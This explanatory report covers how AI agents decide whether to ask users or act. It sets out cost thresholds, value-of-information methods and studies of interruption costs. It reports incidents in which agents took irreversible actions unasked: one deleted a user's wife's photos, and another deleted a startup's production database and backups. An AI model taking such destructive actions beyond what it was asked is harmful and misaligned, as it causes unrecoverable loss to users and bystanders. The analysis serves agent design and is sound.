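# Weighing user attention against harm when an AI agent decides whether to ask or act

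## The decision and the three costs it compares

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person by using other programs. It can search files, edit a spreadsheet, send email or delete records from a database. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and uses the word "tools" only for the software through which an AI agent acts. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it has finished the task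 or needs to check with a person.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent does not know what the cap is. It could pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy, or it could guess, for instance by filing the excess under another category. Asking would take a moment of the employee's time, while guessing might cause no trouble or might lead to an awkward conversation with the accounts department.

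An ask-or-act rule tells an agent, for each proposed action, whether to ask the user first or go ahead. A developer can write the rule out or train it into the model, and either way it can make the agent ask too often or too rarely. An agent that stops at every possible question, as Anthropic notes, gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never asks risks misreading what the user intended.

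### Why a request leaves room for doubt

People leave things out of their instructions, usually because they did not foresee the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report without being told which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page without being told whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each request has at least two sensible readings, which lead to different software.

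An agent can fill some of these gaps without the user's help. Wang and colleagues point out that the answer to a coding question may already be in the project's tests or issue history, and that a purchasing agent may find a missing specification in earlier orders. Other gaps concern preference or intent, which only the user can settle. An ask-or-act rule matters most for the doubts that remain after the agent has looked where it reasonably can.

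Agents do not yet handle that remaining doubt as people do. A human assistant routinely notices missing information and asks for it, but *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes this ability as underdeveloped in language-model agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does sometimes ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 of its completed turns and sorted the reasons it stopped of its own accord. Of these stops, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 35% to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% to get approval before an action. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself did the sorting, and the figures measure how often the agent asked, not how good its questions were. Anthropic concedes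 that some questions may have been unnecessary and that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments.

Judging a decision to ask or act requires measuring how doubtful the agent is and how much the doubt matters. The error probability, q, is the chance that the proposed action is not what the user wanted. The wrong-action loss, L, is how much worse it is to act wrongly than to act rightly. Their product is the expected loss, the average loss per action over many decisions of the same kind. If one action in twenty is wrong and each mistake costs $10, the expected loss is 50 cents.

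Both parts matter, and an agent that considers only q will ask the wrong questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of acting at once with the value of acting after the user answers a question. They ran it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often estimated that asking was no better than answering at once and accepting the correction, even though the request was just as ambiguous.

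### Attention, rework and harm

The first cost is the user's attention. The question cost, written K, is the time, interruption and effort that one question imposes on the user. Wang and colleagues separately count the interruption when a notification arrives, the time the person spends answering, and each period in which the task sits unfinished. *Value of Information* (2026), which studies the same choice under the name "clarify-or-commit", combines the user's time and effort into cognitive load and subtracts it from the value of the result. In practice, designers measure attention in minutes or, more crudely, by the number of questions. The user bears most of this cost. Someone who supervises several agents at once also bears an indirect cost, because a question that one agent could have answered for itself may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer.

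Rework is the time spent undoing or redoing work after a wrong action that can be repaired. It too is measured in minutes or hours, and it falls on the user or whichever colleague cleans up. The amount depends heavily on how far the agent has gone before anyone notices the mistake. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tasks that run to hundreds of steps and supplied missing information at different points. When the agent lacked information about the goal, an answer lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 0.78 to the level the agent reached with no answer. When input data was missing, an answer still helped up to roughly the halfway mark. A plausible explanation is that a mistaken goal spoils everything the agent builds on it, so the agent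 mostly learns from a late answer how much work it must throw away.

Harm is damage that redoing the work does not repair, such as lost records, lost money, or a message that a customer has already read. It often affects someone who had no part in the request. *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* (Landymore) reports that Nick Davidov, a developer, told Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organize his wife's desktop. By Davidov's account, the agent ran a deletion command on what it took for an empty folder and erased 15 years of her photographs. Apple's support staff then led him to an earlier backup, from which he recovered them. The agent had spared Davidov a question, but his wife would have borne the loss if there had been no backup. Because there was one, the mistake led to some anxious hours of repair instead of harm.

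One action can also cause both rework and harm. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data along with the backups stored beside it. The founder, Jer Crane, spent hours reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while his customers did emergency work by hand. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the company could not fully recover data from the most recent months. The story rests on Crane's own account. It is not strictly a case of a misread request, because nobody had asked for a deletion, but it is relevant because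 the agent was unsure how far its command would reach and guessed when it could have asked.

Harm has no standard unit. A company can calculate what lost bookings cost it after the event, but a designer writing the rule beforehand may have only a verbal description of the harm. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of voice-controlled agents, observes that action costs are typically known only in terms such as "hard to undo". Such actions are uncommon, but they include ordinary ones such as emailing a customer. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents built on its models, and Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible, usually without seeing what happened afterwards.

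### The test accounts

From here on, this report compares rules using one example, in which all figures are fictitious. A user tells an office agent to "clear out the old test accounts". "Old" could mean accounts that nobody has opened for a year or accounts that date from before a system change. "Test" could cover every account with that word in its name, including one that a paying customer set up to try the product. "Clear out" could mean hide, close or delete. Asking the user a question takes one minute of their time, valued at $1. The agent is considering three actions.

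| Action | What the agent would do | If it is not what the user wanted | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reformat a report so that the test accounts no longer appear | 10 minutes of rework | $10 |
| B | Email 400 customers to say that their accounts will close | Confusion, complaints and an apology to each | $2,000 |
| C | Permanently delete account records that have no backup | Nobody can restore the records | $500,000 |

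The three loss estimates have different kinds of support. The $10 for action A follows from the price of a minute. The $2,000 for action B is $5 per recipient, which a company might defend by pointing to past complaints. The $500,000 for action C is a judgement about what the records are worth to everyone who depends on them, and another manager might say $50,000 or refuse to name a sum.

Suppose the agent estimates the same 5% chance of error for each action, and assume for now that the user's answer would always stop a mistake. The expected loss is 50 cents for A, $100 for B and $25,000 for C. If a question costs $1, the agent should ask only when the expected loss is more than that, so it should reformat the report without asking but ask before it sends the emails or deletes the records.

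### LookOut and the single scale

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the method behind this comparison for systems in which a person and an automated assistant share the work. It demonstrated the method with LookOut, an assistant that Microsoft Research built on top of the Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier to estimate from the text the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

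LookOut used expected utility to choose between doing nothing, asking and acting. Each combination of what the system did and what the user wanted had a value between 0 and 1. LookOut weighted these values by probability and chose the option with the highest average. Asking typically had a higher value than opening the calendar if the user did not want an appointment, but a lower value if the user did. Asking was therefore the best option in a middle range of probabilities, with a threshold at each end. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold and acted above the upper one.

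Horvitz included attention in the calculation from the start. He listed the cost of bothering a user needlessly among his design principles and took a courteous butler as his model of good behaviour. The values could also change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance to someone deep in another task, so the system should require a higher probability before it acts. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz noted that a threshold set by hand still implies a set of values.

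Current systems keep the same structure. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot controller that chooses between executing a command, asking about it and refusing it. All the costs are in one table and have no unit. Executing an unsafe command has a cost of 20 and asking needlessly about a clear one has a cost of 1, so one unsafe execution counts as much as twenty needless questions. Some readers will find that ratio far too low, and others will object to setting any ratio.

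The second objection hardly applied to LookOut. Its worst mistake was opening an unwanted window, and the user still had to check and save any appointment, so the outcomes differed only in how much of a nuisance they were and fit easily on a scale from 0 to 1. In the test accounts, the outcomes are much further apart. If a wrong deletion scores 0 and the best outcome scores 1, a one-minute question lowers the score by 0.000002. The arithmetic still works, but it is much less clear that anyone can judge both ends of such a scale together.

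### One scale or a ranking

The dispute is therefore whether attention, rework and harm can share one scale, or whether avoiding some errors must take priority over saving any amount of attention. Under a single-threshold rule, the agent measures all three in one unit and asks the user when the expected loss a question averts exceeds the attention it takes. A lexicographic rule ranks one kind of loss strictly above another, so no saving of the lesser kind can outweigh any risk of the greater. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. Developers usually approximate the lexicographic rule with an always-ask list, a fixed set of kinds of action that the agent must ask about first, however sure it is.

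At a 5% error probability, both rules have the agent ask before action C. They differ when the agent is nearly certain. If it has checked the account names, dates and login history, and the chance that the deletion is a mistake has fallen to one in a million, the expected loss is 50 cents. That is less than the price of the question, so the single-threshold rule lets the agent delete the records without asking. A lexicographic rule that ranks unrecoverable loss above attention still requires it to ask.

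Over a million such deletions, the questions would take up nearly 17,000 hours of people's time, worth $1 million at the example's rate, and would prevent on average one loss of $500,000. A defender of the single scale will say that those hours matter to the people who spend them and that a rule should not ignore them. A defender of the lexicographic rule can reply that the $500,000 and the one in a million are both uncertain estimates, and that the people who save time may not be the ones who lose records. Taken literally, however, the lexicographic rule treats no risk as too small to ask about, so the agent would have to ask even before reformatting a report, which carries a remote chance of corrupting the only copy of something important.

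## Setting the threshold when all costs share one scale

The single-threshold rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose the agent has settled on one action and must either take it or ask the user first. Acting has an expected loss of qL, while asking costs K whatever the answer turns out to be. Assume that the answer always settles the matter, so that the agent then does what the user wanted. Asking is cheaper whenever

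qL > K

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold, written q*:

q* = K/L

The agent asks when its error probability is above q* and acts when it is below. Because q* is a ratio of two costs, the unit cancels out. Dollars and minutes give the same threshold, provided that K and L are both in dollars or both in minutes. With a question at $1, the test accounts give these thresholds:

| Action | L | q* | How sure the agent must be to act unasked |
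|---|---|---|---|
| A: reformat the report | $10 | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| B: email 400 customers | $2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| C: delete the records | $500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 99.9998% |

The 5% error probability assumed earlier is half the threshold for the report. It is 100 times the threshold for the emails and 25,000 times the threshold for the deletion, so a moderate error in estimating q would not change either of those two decisions. The thresholds also assume that the user's answer always prevents the mistake. If answers prevent only some mistakes, asking saves less than qL and the threshold rises.

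*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, the study of voice-controlled agents, reaches the same rule by counting gains as well as losses. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right, so that p = 1 − q. A right action brings a gain G, a wrong one does damage C, and a question takes effort κ (the Greek letter kappa). Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Asking is worth G − κ, because the agent gets the action right once it has the answer. According to the study's Proposition 1, acting is at least as good as asking exactly when

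p ≥ 1 − κ/(G + C)

This becomes q ≤ K/L if we write K for κ and L for G + C. The result adapts Chow's reject rule, under which a classifier gives no label when the most probable one is not probable enough to justify the risk of a mistake.

L has to include both G and C because a wrong action does damage (C) and also fails to deliver what the user asked for (G). In the study, the gain is 1 and the effort of a question is 0.3. The agent must then be 85% sure before taking a reversible action with damage of 1, and 97% sure before taking an irreversible one with damage of 10. A designer who counted only the damage would let the agent take the reversible action with a 30% chance of error, when the correct limit is 15%. For the irreversible action, the same mistake barely changes the limit because the damage is ten times the missed gain.

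### The price inside a threshold

Developers often skip L altogether and set a confidence level instead, for example by having the agent act whenever it is at least 95% sure. The formula also runs backwards:

L = K/q*

A 95% confidence level sets the threshold at a 1 in 20 chance of error. If a question costs $1, this implies that every wrong action costs $20, which is the rule's implied price. For the reformatted report, $20 is a little cautious. For the emails, it amounts to five cents for each of the 400 confused customers, and for the deletion, it puts the value of irreplaceable records below that of half an hour of the user's time. Horvitz noted that a hand-set threshold implies such values. The formula makes them explicit, and a developer who finds them absurd has a reason to change the threshold.

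The tradeoff implied by a threshold can be expressed without money. The ratio 1/q* is the number of questions that the rule treats as equal to one mistake, which is 20 in this case. If the agent never asks, the threshold is 1, which implies that no mistake is worse than a question. An always-ask list sets the threshold to zero for every action on it, which no finite L can produce.

People can disagree about how much a loss matters and still agree on whether the agent should ask. At a 5% error probability, a question that costs $1 is worth asking if the loss would be more than $20. The manager who values the deleted records at $500,000 and the one who values them at $50,000 should therefore give the agent the same instruction. Their instructions would differ only if the error probability were between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 50,000. A manager who refuses to name a sum can probably still say whether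 the records are worth more than $20.

### A priced threshold in a voice agent

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* also tested what the price contributes. A voice agent can act wrongly because the speech was meant for someone else, the speaker had no authority to give the order, or the agent misheard it. If the three conditions for a correct action are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the action is right only about 86% of the time, which barely meets the threshold for the reversible case above.

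In a simulation of 200,000 requests, 40% of the proposed actions were high-risk, with damage of 10, and the rest had damage of 1. Two of the rules used the same evidence and formula, but one applied the low-risk threshold to every action, while the other set the threshold according to each action's damage. The fixed-threshold rule took a wrong high-risk action in 1.4% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the variable-threshold rule. The variable-threshold rule asked more often, in 62% of episodes compared with 56%, and had a slightly higher average score, 0.46 compared with 0.42.

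A cruder rule, which confirmed every high-risk action without calculating the harm it could do, did as well as the formula. It scored 0.47 and asked in 66% of episodes. The agent was so rarely 97% sure that the formula let it act unasked on fewer than 1% of high-risk requests, which made the two rules nearly identical in practice. With only two widely separated levels of risk, the formula works much the same as a fixed list of actions to confirm. Rules with tuned thresholds overtook blanket confirmation when the researchers raised the penalty for asking a question to 1 or cut the share of high-risk actions to 20% or less.

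The researchers also tested the rules on recordings from smart glasses, in which some of the speech was side talk meant for other people. On its own, the underlying audio model acted on 41.2% of the side talk. With the cost-based threshold it acted on 8.6%, compared with 19.4% for the best version that relied on prompting alone. Most of this improvement came from better evidence about whom the speaker was addressing, since a rule that used this evidence but ignored costs acted on 9.8%. Weighing costs mattered for high-risk mistakes. When the researchers removed the risk estimate from their main tuned rule, wrong high-risk actions became five times as common on the recordings and 65 times as common in the simulation. The cost values were assumptions in every test, and no real user answered a question.

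In the same study, an automatic search for the rule with the highest expected score selected one that never acted and asked in 78% of episodes. The researchers concluded that a designer must treat the burden on users as a separate objective. But the penalty of 0.3 for a question may have been too low, and raising it could fix the problem without a second objective. The search may also have stopped at a poor solution.

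### Several readings and several questions

The formula q* = K/L applies when there is one proposed action and one question that would resolve all the uncertainty. With a request such as "clear out the old test accounts", the agent has several possible readings, actions and questions. The general method uses the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent hears the answer before deciding.

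*Value of Information* sets out the calculation for language-model agents. Let θ stand for one thing the user might have meant and b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it. U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if θ were correct. An agent that acts now picks the action with the best average, which is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Now take a possible question x. Each answer y would change the agent's probabilities to a new set, b_y, and might change its choice of action. Weighting each answer by how likely it is gives the value of deciding afterwards, and the value of information is the improvement over acting now:

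V_post(b, x) = Σ p(y | x, b) V(b_y)

VoI(x) = V_post(b, x) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(x) − K, provided that the difference is positive. If the agent is only deciding whether to take one proposed action, and the answer always corrects a mistake, VoI(x) equals qL and the rule reduces to the simple threshold of asking when qL > K.

Suppose the agent's only doubt about the test accounts is whether "clear out" means hide them (70% likely) or delete them (30%). Hiding them when the user wanted them deleted costs $10 of rework, and deleting them when the user wanted them hidden costs $500,000. The expected loss is $350,000 for deleting and $3 for hiding. Without an answer, the agent should therefore hide the accounts, so asking saves an expected $3, which is enough to justify a $1 question. A cautious action that the agent can take without asking limits how much a question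 is worth. A designer who considers only the dangerous action will overestimate that value, in this case at $350,000.

If the agent responds sensibly to the answer, a question cannot have negative value before its cost is subtracted, because the agent is free to ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this. That value is zero if no answer would change what the agent does, even if the agent would learn a lot about the user.

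*Value of Information* turns the equations into a loop. A language model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, estimates how likely each answer is, and calculates how each would change its probabilities. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds the burden of asking, updates its probabilities with the real answer, and starts again. It stops when no question is worth asking or it has reached its limit, and then takes the action that looks best.

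Because the loop evaluates only one question ahead, it can choose wrongly. If the example also included a 5% chance that the agent had misunderstood "old", and hiding still cost $10 if anything about it was wrong, the expected loss from hiding now would be $3.35. Asking only about "clear out" would save nothing, because even if the user said "delete", the agent would still hide the accounts rather than accept a 5% chance of deleting the wrong records. Asking only about "old" would save 35 cents. Neither question would save the $1 it costs to ask, so the agent would hide the accounts without asking.

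Planning two steps ahead would reduce the cost. The agent could ask about "clear out" first and raise the second doubt only if the user wants deletion. On average that plan costs $1.65 in questions and remaining rework, about half the cost of hiding the accounts immediately. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant also plans only one step ahead. Designers can avoid some of these cases by letting the agent combine related questions in one message.

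### How the method performed

*Value of Information* compared its agent with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test mixed two guessing games, in which the agent identified an animal from a list of 100 or a patient's illness from a list of 15. In the other tests, the agent used a user's past choices to predict which flight they would prefer, and shopped online from requests with details removed.

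One pair of games shows the intended behaviour. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly with only 55% confidence, while the confidence-threshold method continued to question 17. In the illness game, the threshold method stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and got the diagnosis right. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method behaves this way.

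The overall results are more mixed. The researchers varied the cost of a question in the mixed guessing games with Gemini, and at each cost compared their agent with the best alternative they could find by tuning:

| Cost of one question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
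| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The agent did best when questions had a low or moderate cost and lost at the two higher costs, 0.10 and 0.20. The loss at 0.10 is partly due to an unfair comparison, since the alternative had its threshold tuned for that cost and the agent did not. The loss at 0.20 is harder to excuse, because an agent with accurate probabilities asks only when the answer is worth more than the cost of asking, so on average it cannot do worse than one that never asks. Unless the result was chance, the agent must have overestimated how much its questions would help. The study did find the models' probabilities less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

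The researchers report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables show some further narrow losses, which they may have counted as matches. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, the agent scored 14.14 in the guessing games, well above the best confidence threshold (11.49) but just below a fixed 20 questions (14.40). In the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while asking nothing scored 0.54. The tables are also inconsistent. The agent's score for Gemini at a cost of 0.01 is 8.64 in one table and 7.38 in another, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

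*Value of Information* calls its method "parameter-free". Nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but somebody still has to decide how many points each outcome is worth and how many to deduct for each question. The researchers gave a correct diagnosis 10 points and a correct animal guess 1, and deducted between 0.01 and 0.20 per question. A correct diagnosis therefore offsets 1,000 questions at one end of the range and 50 at the other. A wrong diagnosis scores zero, the same as giving none. These choices suit an experiment, but a hospital would have to justify them before adopting them. The method also deducts the same amount for every question, however many the user has already answered, which the researchers describe as a simplification.

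Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply a related calculation to the details that a program needs before the agent can use it. They use the expected value of perfect information, which is what a question would be worth if its answer removed all doubt, and weigh it against a penalty that discourages redundant questions. Their agent covered 7–39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than strong alternatives did, and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

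### When the user can correct the agent afterwards

So far, the agent has had one chance to learn what the user wants, which is to ask before it acts. Often it has another, because the user sees the result and says what is wrong with it. REVOIR, the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, counts both. It compares two totals:

- Value of acting = expected value of the result now + expected value of a second attempt after a correction − cost of the correction
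- Value of asking = expected value of acting once the user has answered − cost of the question and the answer

REVOIR asks only if the second total is higher. If the agent's action is final, the correction terms drop out of the first total and the comparison reduces to the ordinary value of information.

In the simple threshold, L is lower when a mistake is easy to correct. The $10 loss for reformatting a report was based on a person spending ten minutes repairing it. If the agent can redo the work itself, and the user needs only two minutes to notice and report the mistake, L falls to $2 and the threshold rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. The agent should then ask only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. A correction doesn't lower L for the deleted records, because they are already lost by the time it arrives.

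REVOIR's first test used ambiguous factual questions, and a language model also graded the answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the assistant's answer ended the conversation. In the other, the user could correct it. The researchers compared REVOIR with prompted and specially trained assistants, and with a version that chose which questions to ask by how much uncertainty they removed, whether or not that improved the answer.

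With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one cost setting, REVOIR asked an average of 4.4 questions when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked 2.2 questions and received 1.3 corrections, for a lower total. The other methods all needed more questions and corrections combined when the user could correct them. The gains in quality were small, so REVOIR's advantage was mainly in saving the user effort. With corrections available, its best score was 0.569 after 3.6 questions and corrections, while the version that pursued uncertainty reached 0.577 after 6.9.

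With more time to reason but without REVOIR's calculation, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead covered several readings of a question in one answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Such answers scored better than those of any assistant that asked questions. Covering every reading is reasonable for a factual question if the user does not mind a longer answer, but an agent that must either delete or keep a set of accounts has to choose one.

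The second test was a simulated household in which an assistant planned meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked, but only when it had the examples. Without them, it matched that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

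REVOIR's penalties for asking are as much a matter of choice as those in *Value of Information*. In the household test, each question carried a penalty of 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so 2,000 questions would cancel out a perfect result. In the factual test, a message carried no penalty up to a set number of words, so a short question could interrupt the user without lowering the score. Beyond that limit, the penalty rose to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the length.

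The simulated users are another weakness. The researchers had people read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But the simulated user had accepted seven of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory, so it was a poor guide to when someone would object. REVOIR's results held up when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions. Nobody measured how much of a real person's attention the questions would have taken.

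### Whether people ask in this way

An agent that follows the formula asks more readily as the possible loss grows. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do the same. Their measure of possible loss is expected regret, the average amount a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For a question that removes all uncertainty, expected regret equals the value of information.

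In the first experiment, 125 people played someone answering a question, such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They could list every drink, mention only one type, or ask what the customer felt like. When the list was long, people asked more often if they did not know the customer's taste. When it was short, not knowing made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything. Giving a short list is safe and takes little effort, so it limits the value of a question in the same way as hiding the accounts does.

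The second experiment tested actions instead of answers. The researchers asked 120 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to act or ask when someone gave them an instruction. For example, a friend might ask for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, while in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

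Introducing some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but adding more had no measurable effect. A threshold rule would produce this pattern if both uncertain cases were over the threshold, which they may well have been, since a person guessing between two cabinets is wrong half the time. The experiment cannot show how people treat a risk of 1 in 2,000.

The effect of the stakes fits the formula less well. A serious possible mistake raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 8.5. Someone who followed q* = K/L closely would try a cabinet without asking, since opening the wrong one is about as minor a nuisance as asking, but would almost always ask before picking up the sledgehammer. People's ratings differed in that direction, but only slightly. They were also rating imagined scenarios, so asking took no effort and no real door was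 at risk.

Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a model of expected regret to the first experiment, and it explained the answers better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or cost. They did not extend it to the second experiment. They saw "no obvious common currency" for comparing the time wasted by a long list of drinks with the damage to a door that may be beyond repair.

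## Converting attention, rework and harm into one unit

The threshold q* = K/L requires K and L to be in the same unit. Attention and rework are both measured in time, but a minute of interruption can be more or less burdensome than a minute of repair. The emails and the deleted records need a further step, because nobody can say directly how many minutes an angry customer or a lost archive equals.

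### Minutes of interruption and minutes of repair

The one minute in the example covers reading and answering the question, but not the time the user needs to get back into what they were doing. If that takes another four minutes, K rises to five minutes and the threshold for the report rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. An agent with a 20% chance of error should therefore ask if K is one minute but go ahead if K is five.

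Interruptions also have effects that recovery time doesn't measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found that people interrupted during an office task finished sooner than those who weren't, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. Measuring only time would therefore have counted the interruptions as a benefit. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey (2004), whose work Gulati and colleagues cite, showed that the outcome of a task also depends on when an interruption arrives.

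Some minutes of repair are also more burdensome than others. A user can fix a badly formatted report when it is convenient, but the founder of PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings while his customers were doing emergency work by hand.

### What a late answer can still save

The amount of rework a question prevents also depends on when the agent asks. Gulati and colleagues measured this by supplying missing information at different points in more than 6,000 runs on 84 tasks. In each run, the agent had the information from the start, never received it, or received it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions that a fully informed agent needed.

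The researchers counted the actions before the answer that did not appear in a fully informed run:

| Type of task | Wasted, answer at 10% | Wasted, answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a simulated company | 0% of actions so far | 21.7% of actions so far |
| Short tasks using online tools | 38.4% of actions so far | 52.9% of actions so far |
| Code repair | 0.7 actions | 10.4 actions |

The percentages understate the growth because the agent has also taken many more actions by the later point. But some of the "wasted" actions were exploration that may have helped, so the researchers treat the figures as an upper bound.

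Their explanation is that an agent commits itself as it works. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, they propose that

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Taken literally, this bound is too strict. If the agent's first action depends on the missing information, C(t) is already 1 and the bound implies that an answer is worthless, but an answer one step into a long task is clearly useful. The formula also assumes that the agent cannot undo its work, but it often can when the work is a document or code.

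The study's results are less severe than its abstract, which claims that any kind of answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Late answers did hurt on the short tasks with a missing input, where agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 25% of the time when the answer came 90% of the way through the task, and 33% of the time when it never came. But in code repair, an answer at 90% raised the success rate from 46% to 71% when the goal was missing and from 63% to 75% when an input was missing. A rule should therefore assign less value to a late question without assuming it has none.

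Suppose a question about the test accounts could save all ten minutes of rework on the report if asked at the start, but only one minute if asked near the end. With a 20% chance of error, the expected saving falls from two minutes to 12 seconds, while the question still takes a minute to answer.

An early question probably also interrupts the user less. Someone who has just typed a request is likely to still be at the screen and thinking about it, whereas half an hour later they may be in a meeting. The agents that Gulati and colleagues tested did not tend to ask early. In 300 further sessions where agents could choose to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently. The study also counted agents' actions rather than people's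 minutes, so it shows how the value of an answer declines but not how much of people's time is involved.

Some questions come up only when the work is well under way, and the best time for the agent to ask may then be a bad time for the user. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003), in *Models of Attention*, describe a compromise called bounded deferral, in which a device commits to delivering a message before a deadline and looks for a good moment to interrupt until then. An agent could set the deadline by how quickly the answer is losing value, and work on unaffected parts of the task while it waits.

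### Putting a price on attention

The simplest way to price a minute of attention is by a wage. Caltrans, California's transport department, puts the state's average wage at $37.78 an hour in 2024 dollars, or 63 cents a minute. A wage roughly measures what an employer loses while an employee answers a question, but it stays the same throughout the day and doesn't account for stress or lost concentration.

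Transport economists price time outside work because they have to decide whether a faster road is worth building. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of an hour as a percentage of average hourly income, with upper and lower bounds so that analysts can test how much the chosen value affects their results. Caltrans gives the federal figure for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars, or 36 cents a minute. The federal guidance doubles that value for time spent waiting.

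The value of a minute may also depend on how many minutes come together. In its 1997 guidance, the US Department of Transportation mentioned an argument that people can use a large block of saved time for other things but can do little with a small one. A minute saved on a journey might then be worth less than a sixtieth of a saved hour. The opposite could be true of an agent's questions, since sixty one-minute interruptions probably disrupt a day's work more than an hour-long meeting.

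Eric Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research took a more direct approach and asked people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. Horvitz and colleagues called attention a "critical currency" and built a system that calculated, for each incoming message, the dollar value of showing it now minus the cost of the disruption. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), explain how they obtained that cost. Users stated a price for each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent alert, in each state they might be in, such as deep concentration or conversation. The system then estimated the probability of each state from the person's computer activity, calendar, and sound and video from the office:

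expected cost of an interruption = Σ (probability of each state × stated price in that state)

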